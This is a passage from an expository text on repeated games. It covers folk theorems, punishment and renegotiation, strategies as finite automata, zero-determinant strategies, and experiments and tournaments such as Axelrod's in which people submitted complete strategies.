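2. *Punishment*: hold the deviator to the minmax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain.
3. *Reward*: from then on, give the punished player slightly less than the target, and give everyone else a small bonus compared with what they would get if they had been the one punished.

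If anyone deviates in the punishment or reward phase, the other players begin a new punishment phase against that player. Punishing may lower the punisher's payoff, but only for a fixed number of rounds, while a punisher who refuses loses the bonus forever. A patient enough player will therefore carry out the punishment.

Abreu and colleagues later replaced the dimension condition with a weaker one, which requires only that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Payoffs are equivalent if they differ only in their zero point and unit. When some players have equivalent payoffs, as in the matching game, a result by Quan Wen gives a higher lower bound, the *effective minmax*. The bound is higher because a player with the same interests as the victim may also refuse to punish. In the matching game, the bound is 1/4.

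A further problem arises when punishers have to randomize, because the other players see only the chosen action, not the probabilities used to choose it. Fudenberg and Maskin adjust later rewards so that a punisher gains nothing by favouring the actions that pay him more in the current round. This adjustment depends on the exact discount factor, so a plan that must work at every sufficiently high discount factor can't include it. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) shows that under such a plan, punishers can randomize only between actions that pay them the same in the current round. In one of the paper's examples, this restriction raises the minmax, the lowest payoff to which punishers can hold a player, from 1/2 to 3/4. Apart from the change in the minmax, the paper's folk theorem needs only a condition on dimension like Fudenberg and Maskin's.

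Players also have to find out that someone has deviated. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) extends the theorem to imperfect monitoring by having players use statistical tests to detect deviations. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) is about which networks of players allow a folk theorem.

### One punishment path for each player

A plan for an infinitely repeated game has to cover infinitely many histories, and it could prescribe a different punishment after each one. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that when players discount the future, one punishment for each player is enough. He considered pure strategies and defined a *simple* profile as a main path and one punishment path per player, where a path is an infinite list of what everyone does in every round. Whenever a player deviates alone, from the main path or from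 any punishment path, everyone moves to the start of that player's punishment path. Any path that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce can also be produced by a simple profile that is subgame perfect, so three paths are enough for the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

The proof relies on each player having a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is the case with discounting. Suppose some complicated plan deters Ann from deviating. Her punishment under that plan is itself an equilibrium of the remaining game, so it cannot be worse for her than her worst equilibrium. If we replace every punishment of Ann with that worst equilibrium, the plan still deters her. In Abreu's words, there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". If Ann is tempted to deviate from her own punishment, having to start it again may deter her, as in the peace-and-attack game.

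In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection is the worst equilibrium for both players, because it gives them their minmax payoff. To test whether players can sustain a path, we only need to compare it with that punishment. Suppose δ is 0.3, so that Ann and Bob are too impatient to cooperate in every round. They can still take turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. A player whose turn it is to cooperate gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which has a discounted average of 5δ/(1 + δ), or about 1.15. Refusing gives an average of 1. Taking turns is easier to sustain than constant cooperation because a player can gain only 1 by defecting against a defector, compared with 2 against a cooperator.

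### A known last round

When everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation breaks down in the prisoner's dilemma because the players have nothing to threaten each other with in that round. This changes if the stage game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose we add a third action, "leave". A player who leaves gets 0, and one who stays when the other leaves gets −1. Mutual defection, where each player gets 1, is still an equilibrium of the stage game, and mutual leaving, where each gets 0, is now another.

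Ann and Bob can now cooperate for the first 97 rounds of a 100-round game and defect in the last three. If either defects earlier, both leave in every remaining round. This threat is credible because neither wants to stay when the other leaves. Without discounting, a player who defects in round 97 gains 2 and then loses 1 in each of the last three rounds. A player who defects before round 97 loses more. If both follow the plan, each averages 2.94 per round.

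In *Finitely Repeated Games*, Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved that, under weak conditions, the payoffs in subgame-perfect equilibria of a long enough finitely repeated game can come as close as we like to any feasible payoffs above the minmax. The main condition is that each player gets different payoffs in different equilibria of the stage game. Smith (1995) relaxed this condition in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*. Suppose only Ann has two equilibrium payoffs. The prospect of the better payoff can persuade her to do something in an earlier round that she would otherwise avoid. Bob's payoff can depend on whether she does it, so her choice can be used to reward or punish him.

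Threats can also fail in a game that never ends. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give the example of an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the discount factor starts close to 1 and falls towards 1/2. Each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets *x* and leaves the other with −3. Late in the game, losing 2 in every future round matters about as much as losing 2 now. If *x* is 5, defecting gains 3, so cooperation fails late in the game and then in earlier rounds too, however patient the players were at the start. If *x* is 4, defecting gains only 2. Because the discount factor always stays slightly above 1/2, the future loss slightly outweighs this gain, and a folk theorem holds. Benoît and Krishna conclude that what matters is whether players can still threaten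 each other late in the game.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found another source of threats. Suppose Bob thinks there is a small probability *q* that Ann can only play tit for tat. If she ever departs from it, Bob will know that she is an ordinary player, and both will defect until the end. An ordinary Ann therefore has a reputation to protect. Bob can cooperate until she defects. With *n* rounds left, this gives him on average at least 2*qn* − 1 more than mutual defection, which is a large gain in a long game even if *q* is small.

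Kreps and colleagues calculate that, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no discounting, an ordinary Ann will imitate tit for tat whenever more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain. That is 62 rounds if *q* is 10%, and 602 if it is 1%. These numbers do not depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate most of the time. The bounds are loose, and Kreps and colleagues note that defection may start much later. Even if Bob knows that Ann is an ordinary player, she will still imitate tit for tat as long as she isn't sure that he knows, and he will pretend to believe that she is a tit-for-tat player.

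Andreoni and Miller tested this model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. But a theorist who uses it has to decide what kind of unusual player people have in mind. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that, depending on this choice, the players in a two-player game can get close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax, even if unusual players are very unlikely. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion for players who very nearly have common knowledge of the number of rounds.

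Players can also use money to create a threat for the last round. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) has them pay deposits to an intermediary during the game, which are returned at the end to those who keep to the plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 by defecting in the last round, so a deposit worth more than 2 is enough to prevent it. The players need not commit to paying, because anyone who stops triggers a return to stage-game equilibrium. Only the intermediary is committed, to a fixed rule for refunds. If the game is long enough, this can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than his or her worst stage-game equilibrium.

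### How much the theorem predicts

The folk theorem explains how cooperation is possible, but it explains almost any other pattern of play equally well. If δ is 0.9, there are subgame-perfect equilibria in which Ann and Bob always cooperate, always defect, take turns, or follow the plan in which Ann exploits Bob in every second round. A theorist who observes any of these patterns can explain it by assuming suitable punishments, but cannot tell from the observations whether the explanation is right, because nobody carries out the punishments.

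The same problem arises even when players have no direct way to help or hurt each other. Luo and Wolitzky (2026), in *Folk Theorems for Social Learning*, study people who each receive one private piece of evidence, for example about the risks of smoking, and then repeatedly make a choice that affects only themselves. They see each other's choices but not the results. With many patient people, there can be an equilibrium in which nearly everyone learns the truth. A few act on their evidence at first, against their immediate interest, because doing so may lead others to reveal theirs. In another equilibrium, people learn almost nothing from each other. If anyone acted on their evidence too soon, the others would punish them by waiting longer to act on their own.

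One reply is that the theorem describes what happens as δ approaches 1, and that the players' options are more limited at any particular value. In the prisoner's dilemma, no equilibrium can have permanent cooperation if δ is below 1/2. If δ is 0.7, Ann and Bob can cooperate in every round, but she can't exploit him in every second round, because that requires a δ of about 0.84. We can use calculations like these to predict how patience and payoffs affect behaviour, but to predict which of the remaining equilibria people will play, we also need evidence about their expectations or the conventions they already follow.

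### Renegotiation

Subgame perfection ensures that no player wants to abandon a punishment alone, but the players might agree to abandon it together. Suppose Ann defects against grim trigger. She and Bob now face permanent mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. She could suggest that they go back to cooperating, which gives them 3 each. If Bob would accept, the threat wasn't credible. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that it is inconsistent to assume that players can agree on cooperation at the start but not after a defection.

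They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of the continuations it could prescribe is worse for both players than another. Grim trigger and the plan for the peace-and-attack game both fail this test. But a plan with a different punishment passes it and still sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If Ann defects, she must cooperate in the next round while Bob defects, and then both cooperate again. If she defects during her punishment, she must go through it again in the following round. The same rules apply to Bob.

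As with tit for tat, the penalty deters Ann from defecting if δ is at least 2/3. Once she is due to be punished, she could gain 1 by refusing the penalty but would lose 3 in the next round, so she accepts it if δ is at least 1/3. Bob gets 5 instead of 3 in the penalty round, so he has no reason to forgive her. The plan resembles tit for tat, except that Ann doesn't retaliate when Bob defects to punish her, so she has to take her own earlier defection into account. With penalties of this kind, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax in the prisoner's dilemma.

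In other games the possibility of renegotiation rules out more outcomes. For the two firms that choose their output, the folk theorem allows any division of the maximum profit of 1 in which both earn something. Farrell and Maskin find that a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium must give each firm at least 1/9. A firm punishing its rival must produce enough to make cheating unattractive, but must also earn at least its usual share. If it produces 4/3 and the rival produces nothing, it earns 8/9, and the rival could get at most 1/9 by cheating. If the firms compete by setting prices instead, each must earn almost a third of the profit.

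Cooperation can also disappear completely. In a version of stone, paper, scissors where a win pays 1 and a loss or tie pays 0, the players could average 1/2 each by taking turns winning. But the only weakly renegotiation-proof payoffs are the 1/3 each that they get by choosing at random. To hold Ann to a low payoff, Bob has to randomize fairly evenly, and then he can't win often enough to prefer punishing her to resuming cooperation.

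*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) reports that Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found an incorrect or missing step in Farrell and Maskin's proof that their general conditions are sufficient. We can check the penalty plan for the prisoner's dilemma directly, so it does not depend on that proof.

Even so, the test is weak. Permanent mutual defection passes it because every continuation is the same, although both players would prefer to switch to the penalty plan. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a *strongly* renegotiation-proof equilibrium, in which no continuation is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games have no such equilibrium. For finitely repeated games, *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) shows that as the game gets longer, the set of payoffs that survive renegotiation either shrinks to a single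 point or approaches a connected set of efficient payoffs, where no player can gain unless another loses.

Defenders of ordinary subgame perfection can reply that players may not be able to talk after a defection, or may no longer trust what they hear. It is also hard to say how much past rounds should affect behaviour. Threats can work, and repetition can support cooperation, only if players respond to what happened earlier. Yet one could argue that they should ignore it, because past rounds do not affect the payoffs still to come. Farrell and Maskin take a middle position, in which the past can determine which player does worse from now on but cannot make both accept less than they could have.

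## Repeated-game strategies as finite machines

A strategy for an infinitely repeated game gives an instruction for each of infinitely many histories, yet we can describe grim trigger in one line because the player has to remember only whether anyone has defected. A *finite automaton*, or machine for short, is a strategy written in terms of what the player has to remember. It consists of a finite set of *states*, a starting state, an action for each state, and a transition rule. In each round, the player takes the action for the current state. The transition rule then gives the next state, based on the current state and what happened in the round.

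Tit for tat and grim trigger both need two states:

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | D | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | D | 2 | 2 |

The two machines differ in a single entry, the response to cooperation in state 2. If Ann and Bob both use machines, play eventually cycles. With two states each, there are only four pairs of states, so some pair must recur within five rounds, and from then on play repeats in the same order.

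Some strategies are too complicated for any finite machine to play. Suppose Bob cooperates if Ann has cooperated at least as often as she has defected, and defects otherwise. If Ann keeps defecting, a machine with finitely many states must eventually be in the same state after two different numbers of defections, say 3 and 7. If she then cooperates three times, Bob should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, but the machine takes the same action in both. Most strategies are like this. There are finitely many machines of each size, so we could put them all in one numbered list, and no such list can contain every strategy of the infinitely repeated game.

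### Machines for full and reduced strategies

The transition rules in the table use only the other player's action. This is enough as long as the player follows the machine, because the current state already determines the player's own action. But the machine has no separate instructions for what to do if the player deviates by mistake, so it encodes only a reduced strategy. A full strategy requires transition rules that depend on both players' actions. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, calls a machine with such rules a *full automaton*. We can turn any full automaton into an ordinary one of the same size by assuming that the player takes the prescribed action in every state. The two machines produce the same play against any opponent.

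The grim trigger machine above is the opponent-only version, which is not subgame perfect. In the full automaton for the other version, a defection by either player leads to state 2.

The difference is larger for the penalty plan that survives renegotiation, in which a player who defects must cooperate once while the other defects. Ann's full automaton for it has three states:

| State | Ann's action | Next state |
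|---|---|---|
| Normal (start) | C | "Ann owes" if only she defects, "Bob owes" if only he defects, otherwise normal |
| Ann owes | C | normal if she cooperates, otherwise "Ann owes" |
| Bob owes | D | normal if he cooperates, otherwise "Bob owes" |

If Ann follows the plan, she never reaches the third state, "Ann owes". Without that state, she copies Bob's last action, so the penalty plan and tit for tat are the same reduced strategy. Yet with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, only the penalty plan can be subgame perfect, because it includes the third state.

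### Counting states

Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, measure the complexity of a strategy by the number of different continuations it has across all possible histories. They observe that this equals the number of states in the smallest full automaton that can play the strategy. This automaton has one state for each continuation. In each state, it plays the continuation's first action, then moves to the state for the continuation that remains after the round. No smaller automaton can play the strategy, because two histories that lead to the same state must have the same continuation.

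"Always cooperate" therefore has complexity 1, tit for tat 2 and the penalty plan 3. A plan that punishes a defection for *N* rounds has complexity *N* + 1, and Bob's rule of comparing Ann's totals has infinite complexity. Neyman proves that the complexity of a reduced strategy is the number of different reduced continuations after histories that the strategy allows. By that count, the penalty plan has complexity 2, like tit for tat.

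Kalai and Stanford find that finite machines can approximate the payoffs of every subgame-perfect equilibrium if we ignore arbitrarily small gains from deviating. They also find that in almost all two-player games, if a subgame-perfect equilibrium survives small changes in the discount factors, the two players' strategies must be equally complex.

The number of states measures how much a player has to keep track of while carrying out a strategy, not how hard the strategy is to find. A two-state machine may be the answer to a very difficult problem. The other common measure is how many past rounds the player can look back on, which Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation*, call *bounded recall*. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who recalls the last *m* rounds can always use a machine with 4ᵐ states. The converse fails because the full version of grim trigger has only two states,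 but no limited recall is enough for it. A defection might be followed by any number of rounds in which both players cooperate by mistake.

### When states are costly

In most of game theory, adding unused instructions to a strategy doesn't make a player worse off. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked what happens if it does, however slightly. Two players choose machines for an infinitely repeated game. Each cares first about the average payoff per round and, between machines that earn the same, prefers the one with fewer states.

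Grim trigger against itself is no longer an equilibrium. Neither player ever enters state 2, so Ann can delete it and earn the same 3 per round with a one-state machine that always cooperates. Bob then does better by defecting. Tit for tat fails for the same reason. Each player wants the other to expect a response to defection but would rather not keep the extra state that response requires. Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay when people don't use them regularly.

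A threat survives if the players need its states anyway. Suppose Ann has this machine, and Bob has the same one but starts in state 2:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 2 if the other cooperates, otherwise 1 |
| 2 | C | 1 |

They take turns defecting and average 2.5 each. If Bob defects when it is his turn to cooperate, Ann stays in state 1 and keeps defecting until he cooperates. Her machine needs no extra state to do this. Bob can't drop a state without lowering his average either. Against Ann's machine, he would average only 1.5 by always cooperating and 1 by always defecting.

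Rubinstein also requires that neither player want to change machines during play, so players drop a state as soon as they no longer need it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out mutual cooperation in the long run. Either both players defect forever, or exactly one defects in each round and both average more than they would from mutual defection.

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, drop that requirement. Players choose a machine once and keep it, so they can keep a threat in the machine by using its states at least once. For example, both can defect for two rounds, then cooperate until the other defects, and then start again from the beginning. The opening rounds lower both players' payoffs but use the punishment states. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one opening round would not be enough, because a player who always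 defected would alternate between 1 and 5, averaging 3, the same as cooperation, and would need only one state.

Even so, the set of equilibria is much smaller than in the folk theorem. For symmetric games with two players and two actions, Rubinstein and Abreu prove that all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can mix rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection, or they can take turns exploiting each other, but they can't combine the two patterns. This rules out an equilibrium in which Ann defects only in even rounds while Bob always cooperates. To enforce it, Bob's machine would need separate states for odd and even rounds. Since he cooperates in both, he could merge those states without changing what happens, and Ann would then start defecting in odd rounds too.

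The result depends on how players choose their machines. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) show that the folk theorem holds again if memory is costly and players can choose their machines at random.

### Too few states to count the rounds

Penalizing a machine for each state it has removes threats, but limiting the number of states can make threats work where they would otherwise fail. When both players know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, cooperation unravels from the end. That argument starts with a player who cooperates until the last round and then defects. In a game of 100 rounds, this takes a machine with 100 states. While the other player keeps cooperating, only the machine's own state changes between rounds, so a machine that returned to an earlier state would repeat the same cycle and never defect.

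If neither player can have more than 99 states, the latest round in which either can first defect is the 99th. Defecting then gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in the 100th, so grim trigger against itself is an equilibrium.

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), Abraham Neyman proved that near-cooperative payoffs are possible in equilibrium even when the limit is much larger than the number of rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds *T* is large enough and each player's limit is between *T* to the power 1/*k* and *T* to the power *k*, there is an equilibrium in mixed strategies in which each player's average payoff is within 1/*k* of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

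Players with more than *T* states could count the rounds, so the equilibrium has to use up their states on something else. They begin by sending each other random messages, coded as sequences of C and D, and punish anyone who fails to confirm a message correctly. A player needs states for every message that might arrive, which leaves too few to count the rounds. Few people would recognize this as their reason for cooperating, so the theorem is more convincing as an estimate of how much memory the unravelling argument assumes players have. A machine with 2ᵀ − 1 states (about 10³⁰ for 100 rounds), one for each sequence of actions by the other player, can play every reduced strategy. When players have that many states, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

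In repeated matching pennies, a player with a large enough machine can work out which smaller machine the opponent is using and win every round from some point on. But Neyman reports a theorem by Ben-Porath that this requires an exponentially larger machine. If the larger machine's size grows less than exponentially with the smaller one's, the player with the smaller machine can still secure nearly the full value of the game by choosing a machine at random.

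### Memory-one strategies and win-stay, lose-shift

Much of the research on cooperation uses an even simpler class of strategies. A *memory-one* strategy depends only on the last round. Apart from the opening action, it consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each result of the last round. With the player's own action written first, four well-known examples are:

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
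|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four begin by cooperating. This grim trigger is slightly more forgiving than the full version, because it goes back to cooperating if both players cooperate by mistake.

A player using *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats the last action if it earned one of the two higher payoffs and switches if it earned one of the two lower ones. Ann's response to a defection by Bob therefore depends on her own last action. She defects if she cooperated and cooperates if she defected, whereas under tit for tat she would defect in both cases. The theorem by Kalai, Samet and Stanford, which rules out lasting cooperation with reactive strategies over a range of discount factors, does not apply to win-stay, lose-shift.

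If both players use win-stay, lose-shift, they recover from mistakes quickly. If Ann defects by accident while Bob cooperates, she wins that round and defects again, while Bob loses and switches to defecting. Both then lose, so they switch back to cooperating. Under tit for tat, the same accident would have them take turns defecting forever.

To test for subgame perfection, we need to check two kinds of history. After CC or DD, both players are due to cooperate. Let *T* now stand for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, with 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If Ann defects, she gets *T* instead of 3, then 1 instead of 3 in the next round, and after that nothing changes. She doesn't gain if

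*T* − 3 ≤ 2δ.

After CD or DC, both players are due to defect. If Ann cooperates instead, she gets 0 instead of 1 and delays the return to cooperation by a round, so she never gains.

If *T* is 4, win-stay, lose-shift is subgame perfect whenever δ is at least 1/2. If *T* is 5, δ would have to be at least 1, so the strategy's punishment, a single round of mutual defection, cannot deter a player who discounts the future. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the general threshold as the gain from defecting against a cooperator, divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two rounds of punishment can deter patient players, but the machine then needs a third state.

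A player who responds more slowly needs more patience. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) describes a version of win-stay, lose-shift that responds to the round before last. Odd and even rounds then form two separate games, each with a discount factor of δ². With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ rises from 1/2 to the square root of 1/2, or about 0.71.

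### Zero-determinant strategies

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player can use a memory-one strategy to impose a linear relation on the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. They called such strategies *zero-determinant* because they make a determinant in the proof equal to zero. A 1997 paper by Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described a special case, the *equalizer*, which fixes the other player's payoff.

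Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, gives a short derivation that needs no determinants. Suppose payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Ann wants Bob to average exactly 2. She cooperates with the probabilities in the second column:

| Last round (Ann, Bob) | Ann's probability of cooperating | Change from her last action | Bob's payoff minus 2 |
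|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| C, D | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| D, C | 2/3 | +2/3 | −2 |
| D, D | 1/3 | +1/3 | −1 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, the last column is −3 times the third. Let *x*ₜ be the probability that Ann cooperates in round *t*. Averaging over everything that could have happened in that round gives

Bob's expected payoff in round *t* − 2 = 3(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₊₁).

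If we add this up over *n* rounds, all the probabilities cancel except the first and the last:

Bob's expected total − 2*n* = 3(*x*₁ − *x*ₙ₊₁).

The right side is always between −3 and 3, so Bob's expected total over 100 rounds is between 197 and 203, and his average approaches 2 as the game goes on. This is true whatever strategy he uses, even if he remembers the whole history and knows exactly what Ann is doing.

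Reaching this general result took several steps. Press and Dyson's analysis covered opponents who also used memory-one strategies. Ethan Akin extended it to all opponents, but assumed that the frequency of each outcome converges as the game goes on. Bob can prevent convergence by cooperating and defecting in blocks that are each much longer than all the earlier rounds together. Christian Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2015 that the assumption is unnecessary if players discount the future, and Ueda removed it for players who do not.

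Tit for tat is a zero-determinant strategy too. Ann's probability of cooperating falls by 1 after CD, when she gets 5 less than Bob, and rises by 1 after DC, when she gets 5 more. It stays the same after CC or DD. By the same cancellation, their expected totals never differ by more than 5, however long they play.

Press and Dyson's most surprising strategies were *extortionate*. Suppose Ann cooperates with probability 7/9 after CC, 0 after CD, 2/3 after DC and 0 after DD. Whatever Bob does, her average payoff then exceeds 1, the payoff from mutual defection, by twice as much as his does. He does best by always cooperating, which gives him 2.25 and her 3.5, and he can lower her average only by lowering his own.

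Extortion works as a commitment but not as part of an equilibrium, because if Bob always cooperates, Ann would do better to drop her strategy and always defect. If both players use this strategy, each one's surplus must be twice the other's, so both surpluses are zero and each player's average payoff is 1. *The Art of War* reports a finding by Adami and Hintze that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations, though they can be effective if players recognize their opponents' strategies and adjust to them.

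Extortion can nevertheless succeed against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment in which people played against computers that used extortionate or generous strategies. Generous strategies also impose a linear relation on payoffs, but the player who uses them bears the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation. When the game was long and people knew their opponent was a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate players ended up averaging more than mutual cooperation would have earned them.

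Such a result doesn't make extortion a good general strategy. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that does well in every kind of tournament.

In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) prove that when players discount the future, a longer memory does not give a player more control over expected payoffs. If any strategy, however complicated, can impose a given relation on expected payoffs, so can one that depends only on the opponent's last action and the probabilities the player used to choose his or her own last action. The player has to remember those probabilities, not just the action they led to.

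Discounting limits which relations between payoffs a player can impose. Dimou and McAvoy give a formula for the lowest discount factor δ at which each relation is possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, no δ below 1 lets a player impose equal payoffs. If Ann plays tit for tat and Bob always defects, he gains 5 over her in the first round and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, this lead disappears in the long-run average, but with discounting his average payoff stays 5(1 − δ) above hers.

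## Complete plans collected from people and inferred from their play

When two people cooperate in every round of a repeated game, their actions don't show whether they are using tit for tat, grim trigger or a plan that never punishes defection. Economists can ask people for their complete plans, or watch them play many games and work out which plans would explain what they did.

### The strategy method

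Selten began asking participants for plans in a 1967 experiment on competition between firms. They first played the game until they understood it, and then each wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Brandts and Charness (2011) write in *The strategy versus the direct-response method* that Selten wanted to improve on an older procedure in which people played normally but wrote down a reason for every choice.

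Most economists now use a shorter version, usually called the *strategy method*. Before learning what the first mover has done, the responder states an action for each possible first move, and the experimenter carries out the one that matches the actual move. In *direct response*, the responder sees the first mover's choice and then acts.

The strategy method produces data about situations that rarely arise. In one experiment, the first mover could end the game with 550 points for each player or pass the decision to the responder, who then chose between 400 points each and 750 for the first mover with 375 for the responder. Only five of 66 first movers passed, so direct response would have produced only five responses. The experimenters got 66 because they had asked every responder in advance what they would choose if the first mover passed.

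Standard game theory predicts that people will make the same choices whether they submit a whole strategy in advance or simply play the game. The prediction is based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's claim that a player loses nothing by planning ahead. The economist Alvin Roth doubted the prediction, because people who must submit a whole strategy have to think about every information set, while people who simply play can concentrate on the ones that come up.

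Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen showed no difference, four showed a clear difference, and nine had mixed results. The clearest pattern concerned punishment:

| What the responder could punish | Punished when asked in advance | Punished after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| An unfavourable choice after a deceptive message | 28% | 56% |
| An unfavourable choice after an honest message | 12% | 27% |
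| A selfish choice, when punishment was cheap | 0% | 42% |
| An unequal offer, by rejecting it | 30% | 44% |

Two further studies found a difference in the same direction, making five studies in all (the first two rows come from the same study). If the method made no difference, the chance of all five differing in this direction would be 1 in 32. Results on rewards were weaker. Of six studies, one found that people returned significantly more money with direct response, and four found no difference.

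This matters for repeated games because their equilibria depend on punishments that nobody carries out. If people punish more readily when they are actually facing a defection, their written plans understate the threat. But when punishing was expensive, the method made no clear difference, perhaps because hardly anyone punished.

Brandts and Charness expected games that stir up emotion to show larger differences overall, but did not find this. The number of contingencies people answered for seemed to matter more, since all four clear differences came from the 13 comparisons with at most two. They also know of no case where a change in the game affected plans but not direct responses, though the reverse has happened. An experimenter who finds an effect with the strategy method can therefore be fairly confident that it would appear in ordinary play.

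A responder who sees a first mover's choice also learns something about how first movers behave. *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, an online experiment with over 8,000 participants, varied both the method and the information people had about first movers' choices to separate their effects.

In a related experiment, Andrew Schotter and colleagues compared how people played a game when it was shown as a table and when it was shown as a tree. As in the entry game, one player had a safe option and the other could make a threat that would lower their own payoff if they carried it out. People were much more likely to make the threat, or to give in to it, when they saw the table. The difference shrank or disappeared in more complicated games. People don't always treat the two forms alike, though Kohlberg and Mertens may still be right that an ideal player should.

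### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod collected complete plans from game theorists for a tournament he reported in 1980. He invited them to submit computer programs that would play a 200-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He defined a strategy as a specification of what to do in any situation that might arise, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition in other words. Each of the 14 entries played all the others, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random.

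Tit for tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted, came first with an average of 504 points per game. Two players who always cooperate get 600 each in 200 rounds, and two who always defect get 200. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which attracted 62 entries from six countries. This time each round had about a 0.35% chance of being the last, so entrants couldn't plan to defect in a known final round. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again, and it won again.

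Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in a single game, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won by scoring well with many different programs, so its success depended on which programs were entered, as Axelrod himself pointed out. He calculated that *tit for two tats*, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. He had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program, but nobody submitted it. When someone submitted it to the second tournament, it came 24th because some of the new programs exploited its leniency.

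Even whether each program plays a copy of itself can decide the winner. Suppose 14 programs always defect and one plays tit for tat. Tit for tat gets 199 points against each of the others, while they get 204 against it and 200 against each other. It therefore comes last if programs play only their rivals. If each program also plays itself, as in Axelrod's tournaments, tit for tat gets 600 against its copy and comes first.

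Axelrod responded to such worries by recalculating the second tournament with six different mixtures of entrants. Tit for tat won five of these and came second in the other. This result shows some robustness, but all six mixtures came from the same set of submissions. In 2015, Amnon Rapoport, Darryl Seale and Andrew Colman reanalyzed the data from the first tournament and concluded that tit for tat's success also depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and how success was measured. Their conclusion fits the later comparison of 195 strategies, none of which did well in every kind of tournament.

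### Duopoly programs written by experienced players

Axelrod's entrants did not have to play the game before writing a program for it. *Duopoly Strategies Programmed by Experienced Players* (Uhlich, Mitzkewitz and Selten, 1997) returned to Selten's original procedure. In 1987, 24 economics students at the University of Bonn each wrote a program for both firms in a duopoly game. The firms had different costs and chose their outputs in each of 20 rounds. The stage game has one equilibrium, with outputs of 111 and 69. Because the firms know which round is the last, backward induction gives the same outputs in every round.

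The students first played three 20-round games against each other. In the first, every pair earned less in total than it would have in equilibrium. By the third, eight of the 12 pairs had found outputs that gave both firms more. The students then wrote programs and entered them in three tournaments over several weeks, with time to revise them in between. Their course grades depended on how much their programs earned in the last tournament.

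Writing a complete plan was hard. Four of the first 24 programs crashed because they divided by zero or took the square root of a negative number. In the second tournament, two students had a secret agreement. Their programs began with outputs with an unusual number of decimal places, recognized each other by these numbers, and then maximized the two firms' joint profit. The experimenters prevented this in the final tournament by making the eighth decimal place random. They also excluded one final program, a list of arbitrary outputs unrelated to the strategy its author described in the accompanying paper.

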